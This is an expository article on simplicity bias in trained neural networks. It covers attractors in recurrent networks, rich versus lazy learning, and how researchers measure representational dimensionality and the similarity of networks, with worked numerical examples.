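# Simplicity Bias in the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks, and How It Is Measured

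## Simple functions and simple representations

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions to problems that more complicated solutions would solve just as well. The better-known form concerns the function a network computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. Another form concerns the internal activity that produces those outputs. That activity may vary along a few dimensions or hundreds, and a network that performs several tasks may use the same internal mechanisms for all of them or separate ones for each. Neuroscientists are particularly interested in simplicity bias because they train networks on laboratory tasks and use the results as hypotheses about circuits in the brain.

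Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, and usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples fastest. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Their activities for one input form the hidden vector h, and a linear readout computes the output as a weighted sum of those activities, y = w · h. The network's representation of a set of inputs is the matrix of their hidden vectors, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit.

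### One function, many representations

Two networks can compute the same function but use different numbers of dimensions to represent their inputs. For example, suppose two networks each have two hidden units. For an input x, the first has the hidden vector (x, 0) and the second has (x, x²). Both have readout weights (1, 0), so both output x, and no test of inputs against outputs could tell them apart. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the first network's hidden vectors are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which lie on a straight line. The second network's hidden vectors are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which do not lie on a single line, so it uses two dimensions to compute what the first computes with one.

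The squared unit does not affect the output because the readout multiplies it by zero. More generally, the readout null space is the set of hidden directions v for which w · v = 0. Adding any such v to the hidden vector does not change the output. With N hidden units and k independent outputs, the null space has N − k of the N hidden dimensions, which is nearly all of them in a wide network. *Constraints on neural redundancy* gives an example from neuroscience, in which ten-dimensional neural activity controls the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor. Eight of the ten dimensions have no effect on the cursor. In the other two, called the row space, exactly one pattern of activity produces any given velocity.

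As in the toy example, other networks can compute the same function with very different hidden representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every solution available to a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, y = W₂W₁x. One way to get a new solution is to replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel in the output, but every hidden vector h becomes Qh. Drawing on the full set of solutions, they found one in which the hidden vectors of a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answer for every item. They also reshaped the hidden activity of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image.

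Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that, for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling hidden features. Duplicating a unit or scaling it by a nonzero factor leaves the dimension unchanged, but changes how the variance is shared among the existing directions. Adding a unit with zero readout weight, like the x² above, can introduce a new direction.

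A network's function alone does not determine its representation. Braun and colleagues showed that if the network must also compute the function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the data determine how similar the hidden vectors for any two inputs are. The vectors can then differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole set. Ordinary training may or may not meet this extra requirement.

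A claim that a network's function is simple does not automatically apply to its representations, or vice versa. Functions have their own complexity measures, such as the compressed length of a list of their outputs. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) claim simplicity only for a network's embeddings (its hidden vectors), not for its function.

### Recurrent networks and their attractors

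In the networks above, activity passes once from input to output. In a recurrent neural network (RNN) the hidden units also feed back to one another, so the hidden state at each moment depends on the state just before:

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + input)

Here W is the matrix of recurrent weights, and tanh maps each unit's sum to a value between −1 and 1. Turner and Barak's *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* uses this equation with a linear readout at every time step. The state of an N-unit network is a point in N-dimensional space, and a run of the network traces a path through that space. Each row of the representation now corresponds to a time point.

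*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, a single state that reproduces itself. For example, in a single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input, a state of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.38, then 0.64, and settles at about 0.96, while a state of −0.1 settles at about −0.96. A brief push in either direction therefore has a lasting effect, so the unit can store one bit.

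Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a 1,000-unit network on the three-bit flip-flop task. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random times on three input channels, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel, so the network must be able to store any of eight combinations of signs. Sussillo and Barak searched for states at which the network's activity stops changing and found 26 of these fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Others were saddles, which draw the network's state in from almost every direction but push it away along one. These saddles governed the switches from one memory to the next.

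To remember a quantity such as 0.37, rather than just a sign, a network needs a continuous range of resting states. A line attractor provides this range with a line of fixed points, each representing one value. Remembering two quantities requires a plane. Small changes in the weights can disrupt these attractors. A single linear unit with recurrent weight exactly 1 holds any value forever, but with weight 0.99 it keeps only about 37% of the value after 100 steps. Khona and Fiete note that, in circuits of linear neurons generally, feedback must cancel decay precisely. Trained networks use approximate attractors instead. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that, in a diverse set of RNNs trained to remember a circular variable such as an angle, every solution had a slow manifold, a surface along which the state drifts only gradually.

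A network at rest gives a constant output, so it cannot produce a rhythm. It can do so with a limit cycle, a closed loop that the network's state travels around and returns to after a disturbance. *One step back, two steps forward* (2018) predicts that a network trained to keep oscillating at a remembered frequency will have a stable limit cycle for each frequency it has learned. Training with an algorithm called FORCE produced these cycles, but training with another, LMS, left the network with only one cycle and therefore one frequency.

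### Three senses of a simple representation

A representation may be simple because it occupies few dimensions, because its dynamics contain few objects (such as attractors), or because several tasks reuse the same parts. Researchers use the phrase "simplicity bias" for all three. Huh and colleagues use it to mean few dimensions, while Turner and Barak use it to mean that networks share attractors and reuse dynamics, forming no more objects than the tasks require.

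The number of dynamical objects in a network, such as fixed points and limit cycles, does not determine how many dimensions its activity occupies. Eight stable fixed points could all lie along one straight line, while a single limit cycle can wind through many dimensions. For this reason, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a ring is one, because one angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension, the number of straight axes needed to contain it, is two if the ring is flat and can be far larger if the ring is twisted. They point to recordings from the cells that track head direction in mice, where the activity forms a twisted ring with an embedding dimension much larger than one.

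Reuse is also distinct from low dimensionality. Two tasks could each have their own pair of fixed points in one shared plane, so that the representation has few dimensions but the tasks reuse none of the same structure. Tasks can also share units without sharing a computation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that RNNs trained on many cognitive tasks have subspaces that selectively support different computations, even in networks whose individual units show no such specialization. Counting shared units in those networks would suggest reuse even where the computations occupy different subspaces.

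Counting dimensions can also miss how a network's activity relates to its output. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained two RNNs to generate a rotating signal, one with small output weights and one with large. Capturing 90% of the variance of the hidden activity took four dimensions in the network with small output weights and five in the other, so the two are nearly equally simple by that measure. But the two largest components of the activity reconstructed the output almost perfectly with small output weights (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit) and hardly at all with large ones (R² = 0.005). The network with large output weights needed eight components for a good reconstruction. Its largest components, like the x² unit, were doing something other than producing the output.

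### What a bias has to be measured against

Suppose a 1,000-unit network learns the flip-flop task and its eight memory states span three dimensions. The task requires at least three, because a linear readout cannot produce three independent outputs from fewer hidden dimensions, so this result alone does not show a bias towards few dimensions. Eight points can span as many as seven dimensions, and a network that used all seven could give the same outputs by putting the extra four in the readout null space. A bias towards few dimensions would mean that training ends up near three even though seven would also work.

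Neuroscientists met this problem early, because recordings from hundreds of neurons repeatedly had only a handful of dimensions. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed that the simplicity of the experimental tasks could explain this. They defined neuronal task complexity as, roughly, the range of conditions in an experiment divided by how far a condition must change before the neural activity stops resembling what it was. They derived that the dimension of the trial-averaged activity cannot exceed this quantity, however many neurons one records. Their data from monkeys reaching in eight directions fitted the explanation. *How the brain might work* (2017) also concludes that low-dimensional signals in the brain may be an artifact of overly simple tasks.

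The bound does not settle the question, because it takes the smoothness of the activity as given. A network that encoded the same reaches in more rapidly varying activity would have a higher bound. If training favours smooth activity, the bound already reflects part of the simplicity bias.

The claim requires a comparison with other solutions shown to do the task equally well. Researchers can write down every such solution for small linear networks, but they have had to search for them in recurrent networks. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to stay silent for a fixed delay and then respond. Some networks did this with a line of slow points and others with a limit cycle, although nothing in the task was rhythmic. Both gave equivalent results during the trial, but afterwards the networks with a limit cycle repeated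 their sequence, while those with slow points came to rest. Larger learning rates and a short waiting period after the response each made limit cycles more likely. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes several solutions to a single memory task, including one with four stable fixed points, one with a single fixed point and a slow manifold, and one with a limit cycle.

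When Turner and Barak trained networks under conditions that let two tasks share an attractor, the networks shared it. They then took networks that already had separate attractors and retrained them under the same conditions, with added noise. The attractors stayed separate. The more elaborate solution was therefore available and stable, but training from scratch did not reach it, so the sharing reflects a bias rather than a hard constraint.

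Two solutions can perform equally well on the training task but differently elsewhere. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised networks for hidden activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of ordinarily trained networks. The resulting alternatives sometimes did better on difficult cases or on inputs unlike the training data. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) found that in a minimal recall task, efficient use of weights favours low-rank solutions, while efficient use of activity favours high-rank ones. Whether a low-dimensional solution is the more efficient one therefore depends on which resource is being conserved.

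### Rich and lazy learning

The comparison also has to include the same network before training, because training sometimes barely changes the representation. In lazy learning, the hidden activity stays close to what the random initial weights produced, and the network fits the data through tiny weight changes whose effects on the output add up. In rich learning, also called feature learning, the hidden activity changes substantially.

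The scale of a network's output affects how much its hidden units change during training. If the output is multiplied by a large factor α, a tiny change in the hidden units is enough to correct the error, so training ends before they have changed much. If α is small, they have to change a lot. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) illustrates this with a 200-unit network trained to imitate a network with three hidden units. At α = 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and clustered around the directions of those three units. At α = 30, the weights barely moved, though the error still fell.

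Initialization scale, the size of the random weights before training, has a similar effect. Small initial weights tend to give rich learning, and large ones lazy learning. For recurrent weights, the scale is usually written g. Sussillo and Barak draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, where N is the number of units. Dividing by N keeps a unit's total input from growing with the network. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) compares small and large initial weights on the XOR task, in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. When the initial weights were small, the input weights came to point at the four input types. When the initial weights were large, the input weights stayed near their starting values, only the readout learned, and learning was much faster.

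Whether learning is lazy or rich depends on more than the overall scale of the initial weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that even small weights can give lazy learning if their sizes differ between layers. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) finds that in recurrent networks, the switch depends on both the initial scale and how long the task requires the network to retain information. Its rich networks first align their input, recurrent and output weights and then strengthen them, while its lazy networks combine the timescales already present in their random initial weights to approximate the target.

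A low dimension measured in a lazy network therefore reflects its random starting weights more than its training. Rich learning allows training to introduce a bias, but that bias need not be toward fewer dimensions, because hidden activity can change a great deal and end with more dimensions than it had at the start.

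## Measuring how many dimensions a representation uses

Whether training reduces the dimension of a representation depends partly on how one counts dimensions. Researchers use at least five measures, and two of them can give values as different as 4 and 101 for the same hidden activity. Four count straight axes. The fifth, intrinsic dimension, counts the coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface.

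### Counting straight axes

The hidden vectors for a set of inputs form a cloud of points in a space with one axis per hidden unit. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the cloud new perpendicular axes. The first runs in the direction in which the points vary most, the second in the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the representation matrix measure how far the cloud extends along each axis. If one first subtracts each unit's mean activity, the variance λᵢ along axis i is proportional to σᵢ². The four linear measures summarise these numbers in different ways:

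- The algebraic rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.
- The 95% count is the smallest number of principal components that together hold at least 95% of the variance.
- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. The exponent is the entropy of the pᵢ, which is largest when they are all equal.

Suppose a centred matrix has singular values 8, 1 and 1. Its algebraic rank is 3. The variances are proportional to 64, 1 and 1, so the first component accounts for 64/66, or 97%, of the variance, and one component is enough to reach the 95% threshold. The participation ratio is 66² / (64² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.06. The normalised singular values pᵢ are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.64, so the effective rank is exp(0.64), or about 1.9.

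If the three singular values were equal, all four measures would give 3. Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimensionality as the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the data. The measures differ in how they count dimensions of unequal size. The participation ratio (1.06) is lower than the effective rank (1.9) mostly because it uses variances, which here are the squared singular values, instead of the singular values themselves. An effective rank computed from the variances 64, 1 and 1 would be 1.17.

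The gap can be much wider. Consider a second matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, so that half the variance lies in the weak directions:

| Measure | Singular values 8, 1, 1 | Singular values 10, then 1 a hundred times |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | 3 | 101 |
| 95% count | 1 | 91 |
| Effective rank | 1.9 | 89 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 4.0 |

The algebraic rank doesn't depend on the sizes of the nonzero singular values, so a direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the main one. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, prefer the participation ratio because a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the rank by one. The 95% count leaves out everything beyond the cut-off, and the result depends on the cut-off chosen. At 99%, for example, the first matrix needs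 all three components. The participation ratio gives little weight to a long tail of weak directions, even when the tail holds half the variance. The effective rank gives the tail more weight, which is a drawback if the tail is noise. None of the four measures shows which directions control the output.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the effective rank because the ordinary rank is a whole number, which makes it hard to minimise numerically. They proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rotating the activity or multiplying all of it by a constant changes neither the effective rank nor the participation ratio. This is useful for comparing a network before and after training, since training can change the overall size of the activity without changing its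 shape.

Some papers report the entropy itself as the effective rank, without taking its exponential. Huh and colleagues do this "for convenience". On their scale, the first matrix would score 0.64, which is less than one dimension. They plot values between about 1.4 and 2.2 for networks of various depths, which correspond to roughly 4 to 9 dimensions.

Huh and colleagues also compute the entropy from a matrix of similarities between pairs of inputs, instead of from the activity. If the similarities are inner products, the singular values are the squares of the original ones, so 8, 1 and 1 become 64, 1 and 1, and the entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.16. They use cosine similarity, which also rescales every hidden vector to length 1. The "effective rank" of the first matrix can therefore be 1.9, 1.17, 0.64 or 0.16, depending on which matrix is used and whether the entropy is exponentiated. Trends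 within one paper still hold, but numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

### Curved lines and nearest neighbours

Suppose 100 hidden units become active one after another, with activity passing smoothly from each unit to the next. The time since the start determines the whole hidden vector, so the vector traces a curve with intrinsic dimension 1. But the curve spans all 100 axes, so its algebraic rank is 100. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proves more generally that when activity depends on a fixed number of underlying variables, its linear dimension can grow without limit as the number of neurons grows.

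*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) treats the dimension found by linear methods as an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. The algebraic rank is such a limit, but the participation ratio can be lower than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a solid, cigar-shaped cloud with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 3, because locating a point in it takes three coordinates, but its participation ratio is 1.06.

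Most estimators of intrinsic dimension look at how the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In m dimensions the number grows as the radius to the power m. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a formula. For a point x, let Tⱼ be the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from the k nearest neighbours is

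m̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over j = 1 to k − 1.

The formula works because log(Tₖ / Tⱼ) averages about 1/m when points are spread evenly around x. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the estimate is 1.3. With neighbours at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the estimate is 7.4, because in high dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points and over k from 10 to 20. In their simulations, very small k gave unreasonably high values and large k gave values that were too low.

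They also tested a cloud of five correlated variables. The intrinsic dimension estimate stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1, when the cloud became almost a line. The participation ratio of the same cloud is already 2.5 at a correlation of 0.5. If training stretches a cloud in one direction without flattening it in the others, the participation ratio therefore falls while the intrinsic dimension stays the same.

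The most common estimator for neural networks is TwoNN, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only two neighbours per point:

1. For each of the N points, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁.
3. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and assign the i-th one the value F = i/N, the fraction of ratios no larger than it.
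4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension d.

The plot is straight because the probability that μ exceeds a value u is u⁻ᵈ. This follows from the volumes of two regions, the ball that reaches out to the first neighbour and the shell between the first neighbour and the second. If the density of points is constant nearby, these two volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The density sets the scale of both, so it cancels in the ratio of the shell's volume to the ball's, which equals μᵈ − 1. The density therefore only has to be roughly even out to the second neighbour.

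Half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 for a line, 1.41 for a surface and 1.07 for ten dimensions. A few unusually large ratios can pull the fitted line down, so Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10%. This raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16 for a 20-dimensional dataset with extreme outliers. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

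### A test on noisy spheres

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, planned to measure the intrinsic dimension of hidden activity in small networks, and first tested the estimators on spheres of dimension 1 to 8. To match the conditions of the planned measurements, Adly sampled 500 points from each sphere in a 32-dimensional space and added noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN's estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18. It estimated 18.7 for a circle, which has a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the network measurements.

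Adly blames the small sample, the curvature and the large number of surrounding dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that noise matters most. With 500 random points on a circle of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.006 away. If 0.05 is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the 32 coordinates, noise alone separates two points by about 0.4. The nearest neighbours are then mostly points whose noise is similar, so TwoNN largely measures the noise.

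Noise distorts dimension estimates less when the surrounding space has fewer extra dimensions. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) added noise to a 10-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, and TwoNN's average estimates were 9.40, 9.82 and 10.51 at three noise levels. Hidden layers usually have hundreds or thousands of units, so Adly's test resembles them more closely than this one does.

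The participation ratio also failed Adly's test, partly because it measures how many linear directions the data spreads across, not the data's intrinsic dimension. A noiseless circle is one-dimensional but has a participation ratio of 2 because it lies in a plane.

Without noise, nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. Levina and Bickel explain that the formula needs many points close together, which requires enormous samples in high dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension. It also notes that some image models now produce vectors with 4,096 entries. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) found no estimator that performed satisfactorily on nonlinear datasets with more than six dimensions.

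Because of this shortfall, some researchers present their estimates as lower bounds, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) does for its TwoNN values. This is reasonable for clean data, but Adly's circle shows that noise can push a TwoNN estimate far above the true dimension.

### Sample size and noise

The participation ratio also depends on the number of inputs. For a matrix with P inputs and Q recorded units, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

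1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true,

which holds when all three quantities are large and the hidden vectors have similar lengths. If the true value is 50, a recording of 100 neurons responding to 100 stimuli gives about 25. In an artificial network one can record every unit, so only the number of inputs matters.

A small sample also makes differences in dimensionality look smaller. If training lowers the true participation ratio from 500 to 50, the value measured with 100 inputs falls only from 83 to 33, so a tenfold reduction looks like a 2.5-fold one. The error occurs because the formula averages products of activities, and some of those products use the same input twice. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves those products out. When they measured the language model Llama 3 with a tenth of their 483 sentences per language, the uncorrected values were much too low, though they still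 showed the same overall pattern across layers.

TwoNN estimates also drift with sample size. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, used simulations of a small molecule whose shape has exactly 24 independent coordinates. The estimate rose from 7.6 with 100 configurations to 15.6 with 200,000. For N points in d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks as N^(−1/d) and the main error as N^(−2/d), so when d = 24, halving that error takes about 4,000 times as many points. Capelli fitted the predicted drift and extrapolated to an infinite sample, which gave 23.5 to 25.3 depending on how many correction terms the fit included. TwoNN estimates from samples of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

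With noisy data, a larger sample can make the estimate worse. As points become denser, the distances between neighbours shrink to the scale of the noise, which adds an error that grows as N^(2/d). Facco and colleagues illustrated this with 50,000 points on a plane, adding slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct value of 2, while larger ones gave higher values. They recommend computing the estimate for many subsample sizes and looking for a range over which it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gride, which compares more distant neighbours and so can examine larger scales without discarding points. A constant range may not exist, though, since Capelli's estimates were still rising at 200,000 points.

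The dimension of a representation may itself differ between scales. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a sheet of paper, which is three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules and two-dimensional at the scale of someone drawing on it. They measured both a local and a global dimension for each layer they studied.

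Noise affects linear measures too, especially in wide networks. Suppose the activity of 1,000 units varies equally along three directions, and each unit also has independent noise whose variance is 1% of the variance along any one of those directions. The algebraic rank rises from 3 to 1,000, and the participation ratio from 3 to about 53. If each input is available twice with different noise, Chun and colleagues can remove most of this error by multiplying activities from one run by activities from the other. For an artificial network, it is simpler to switch off any injected noise while measuring.

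### Centring, layers and time points

Subtracting each unit's mean can change the measured dimension as much as training does. Suppose a cloud of activity has variance 1 in each of three directions and its mean lies 10 units from zero in a fourth. Its participation ratio is 3 with centring but 1.06 without, because the shared offset then acts as a very large extra component. Units that can only be positive routinely produce such offsets. Chun and colleagues distinguish centring each unit across inputs, which leaves the variation that the inputs cause, from centring each input across units. The two generally give different dimensions.

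Even within a layer, the measured dimension depends on where the measurement is taken. Recanatesi and colleagues found that applying the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative activity to zero, multiplied the intrinsic dimension by 1.16 on average. They also measured each class of images separately, which leaves out the differences between classes. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own hidden vector in every layer, and researchers often use the last token's vector because it can depend on the whole text. Comparisons between layers need particular care because Schulte and Rügamer prove that the rising estimates often reported for early layers cannot reflect the true intrinsic dimension.

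For a recurrent network, the rows of the matrix are time points. If the network rests for most of a trial, most rows are nearly identical and the result mostly reflects the resting state. Closely spaced time points can also make TwoNN overestimate the dimension. A state's two nearest neighbours may be the states just before and just after it, at almost equal distances. The ratio μ is then close to 1, which produces a high estimate even if the path is a simple curve. Drawing time points at random from many trials reduces this problem.

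A report of a linear measure should therefore give the formula, including whether it uses singular values or variances and whether it exponentiates the entropy. It should also state the layer, the number and choice of inputs or time points, and the centring. Publishing the singular values would let readers compute whichever linear measure they prefer. A report of intrinsic dimension should add the number of neighbours and any discarded points, and show how the estimate changes with sample size. It should also include a test like Adly's, on synthetic data with the same number of points and units and the same amount of noise as the real data, because a TwoNN estimate of 18.7 may come from a circle, which is one-dimensional.

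## Measuring whether dynamics are shared across tasks or networks

Counting dimensions does not show whether two tasks share an attractor or whether two networks solve a task in the same way. Researchers use other measures for this, some to compare tasks within a network and some to compare networks.

### Two tasks in one network

Turner and Barak collect the hidden states that a network reaches on each of two tasks and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets with a flat boundary. If both tasks use the same attractor, the sets overlap and the classifier fails.

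A successful classifier is weaker evidence for separate attractors. In a 100-unit network, a flat boundary can split almost any 101 points in any way, so 50 noisy states from each task would be separable even if both tasks used one attractor. Testing the classifier on new trials guards against this. The required outputs can also guarantee that a classifier succeeds. In one of Turner and Barak's training conditions, the output for the active task is positive and the output for the idle task must be zero, so the difference between the two outputs identifies the task. Each output is a weighted sum of hidden activity, which makes that difference a linear classifier, and the two tasks will therefore be separable in every network that has learned them. Two tasks can also use opposite ends of a single line attractor, in which case their states are separable even though the tasks share the attractor.

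Turner and Barak also compute a variance ratio, which they call the F-factor:

F = V_between / V_within

V_within is the average of the two tasks' variances, and V_between is the amount by which the variance of the pooled states exceeds it. A ratio F near zero suggests reuse. With equal numbers of states per task, V_between equals D²/4, where D is the distance between the centres of the two sets of states, so F does not capture any other difference between them. Suppose one task has fixed points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both sets are centred on the origin, so F is zero, and no straight line separates them. Both measures would suggest a shared attractor, even though the tasks have no fixed point in common.

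A third measure uses the recurrent weight matrix W instead of the activity, and counts its unstable eigenvalues. Near the zero state tanh(x) is approximately x, so without inputs or biases the network follows h(t+1) ≈ W h(t). Each eigenvalue is the factor by which W multiplies activity along a particular direction. An eigenvalue is unstable if its magnitude exceeds 1, because activity along that direction then grows until the tanh limits it, and the network can settle somewhere other than zero. The single unit with recurrent weight 2 has one unstable eigenvalue and two stable fixed points, and two such units with no connection between them have two unstable eigenvalues and four stable fixed points. If a network learns more tasks without gaining unstable eigenvalues, it is probably reusing its attractors.

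The number of unstable eigenvalues does not determine the number of attractors. If each of those two units also excites the other with weight 0.9, the eigenvalues are 2.9 and 1.1. Both are still unstable, but only two stable fixed points remain, near (0.99, 0.99) and (−0.99, −0.99). The eigenvalues for oscillations come in pairs, so a single limit cycle can add two to the count. The count also depends on the starting weights. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix with initialization scale g fill a disc of radius g roughly evenly, so at g = 1.5 more than half are unstable before training begins. Turner and Barak's networks start with weights small enough that no eigenvalues are unstable.

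### Searching for fixed and slow points

A more direct approach is to find the attractors and check which tasks use them. Researchers hold the input constant and search for hidden states h where the squared step |h(t+1) − h(t)|² is close to zero. They usually start from states the network visited during trials and adjust each one to reduce the step. Running the network until it comes to rest also works, but it finds only stable points, not saddles. The eigenvalues of the linearised dynamics around each point then show whether it is stable. If trials of both tasks end at the same points, the tasks share them.

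The results depend on how small a step counts as zero. For the linear unit with recurrent weight 0.99, the squared step is 0.0001h². With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, every state between −1 and 1 counts as a slow point, and the unit appears to have a line attractor. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, only states within about 0.003 of zero count. Qian and Pehlevan report points with values from 5 × 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁹, because their tasks involve different timescales. Their total also depends on how close two points must be to count as one.

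Finding a fixed point does not show that the network uses it. Some of Qian and Pehlevan's networks had unstable fixed points but did not directly use them to store the quantity they had to remember. Fixed points also depend on any constant input. If a cue stays on throughout each trial to identify the task, each task has its own update rule, and a search under one cue does not reveal the fixed points under another.

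A search also gives no single number for how similar two networks are. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes comparisons based on such points as only qualitative.

### Comparing the activity of two networks

To compare two networks, researchers usually give both the same inputs and record their representations as matrices X and Y, where row i of each comes from the same input. The units of the two networks need not correspond, so any measure has to allow for some change of axes, and measures differ in which changes they allow.

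Linear predictivity is the fraction of Y's variance that the best linear map from X can reproduce:

r²(X → Y) = 1 − min_M ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here M is any matrix of weights, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The result depends on which network is used to predict the other. For example, the two toy networks from the beginning have hidden vectors (x, 0) and (x, x²) for the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Once each unit's mean is subtracted, the second network predicts the first perfectly, because it contains x. The first predicts only 75% of the second's variance, because no linear function of x reproduces any of the variation in x² over these inputs.

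Predictivity can be high by chance. An unrelated network with N independently varying units will predict about N/P of the variance over P rows, and all of it once N reaches P. Two networks that solve the same task must also have some of their activity in common, because the required outputs can be read out linearly from each. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalise similarity only in the readout null space, the part of the activity that doesn't affect the outputs.

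Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between inputs. For each network, it takes the dot product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs and then measures how well the two resulting tables agree. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that for centred activity this reduces to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

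The score is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage, because gradient descent is also sensitive to such stretching and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components.

The score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does not change when a representation is stretched. CCA finds the direction in X and the direction in Y whose activities correlate most strongly, repeats this for further pairs, and averages the correlations. Like the algebraic rank, it gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same score to all representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. Wide networks measured on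 few inputs can therefore appear identical.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first keeps only enough principal components to explain a chosen share of the variance. This makes the result less sensitive to small perturbations but can discard components that matter for the task. In Schuessler and colleagues' network with large output weights, for example, a 90% cut-off would drop three of the eight components needed to reconstruct the output well.

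*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score by chance, and that this score grows with the ratio of units to inputs. For independent Gaussian noise in d units and n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d). Two unrelated 1,000-unit networks would score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.91 on 100. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further, especially for deeper networks, which have more pairs.

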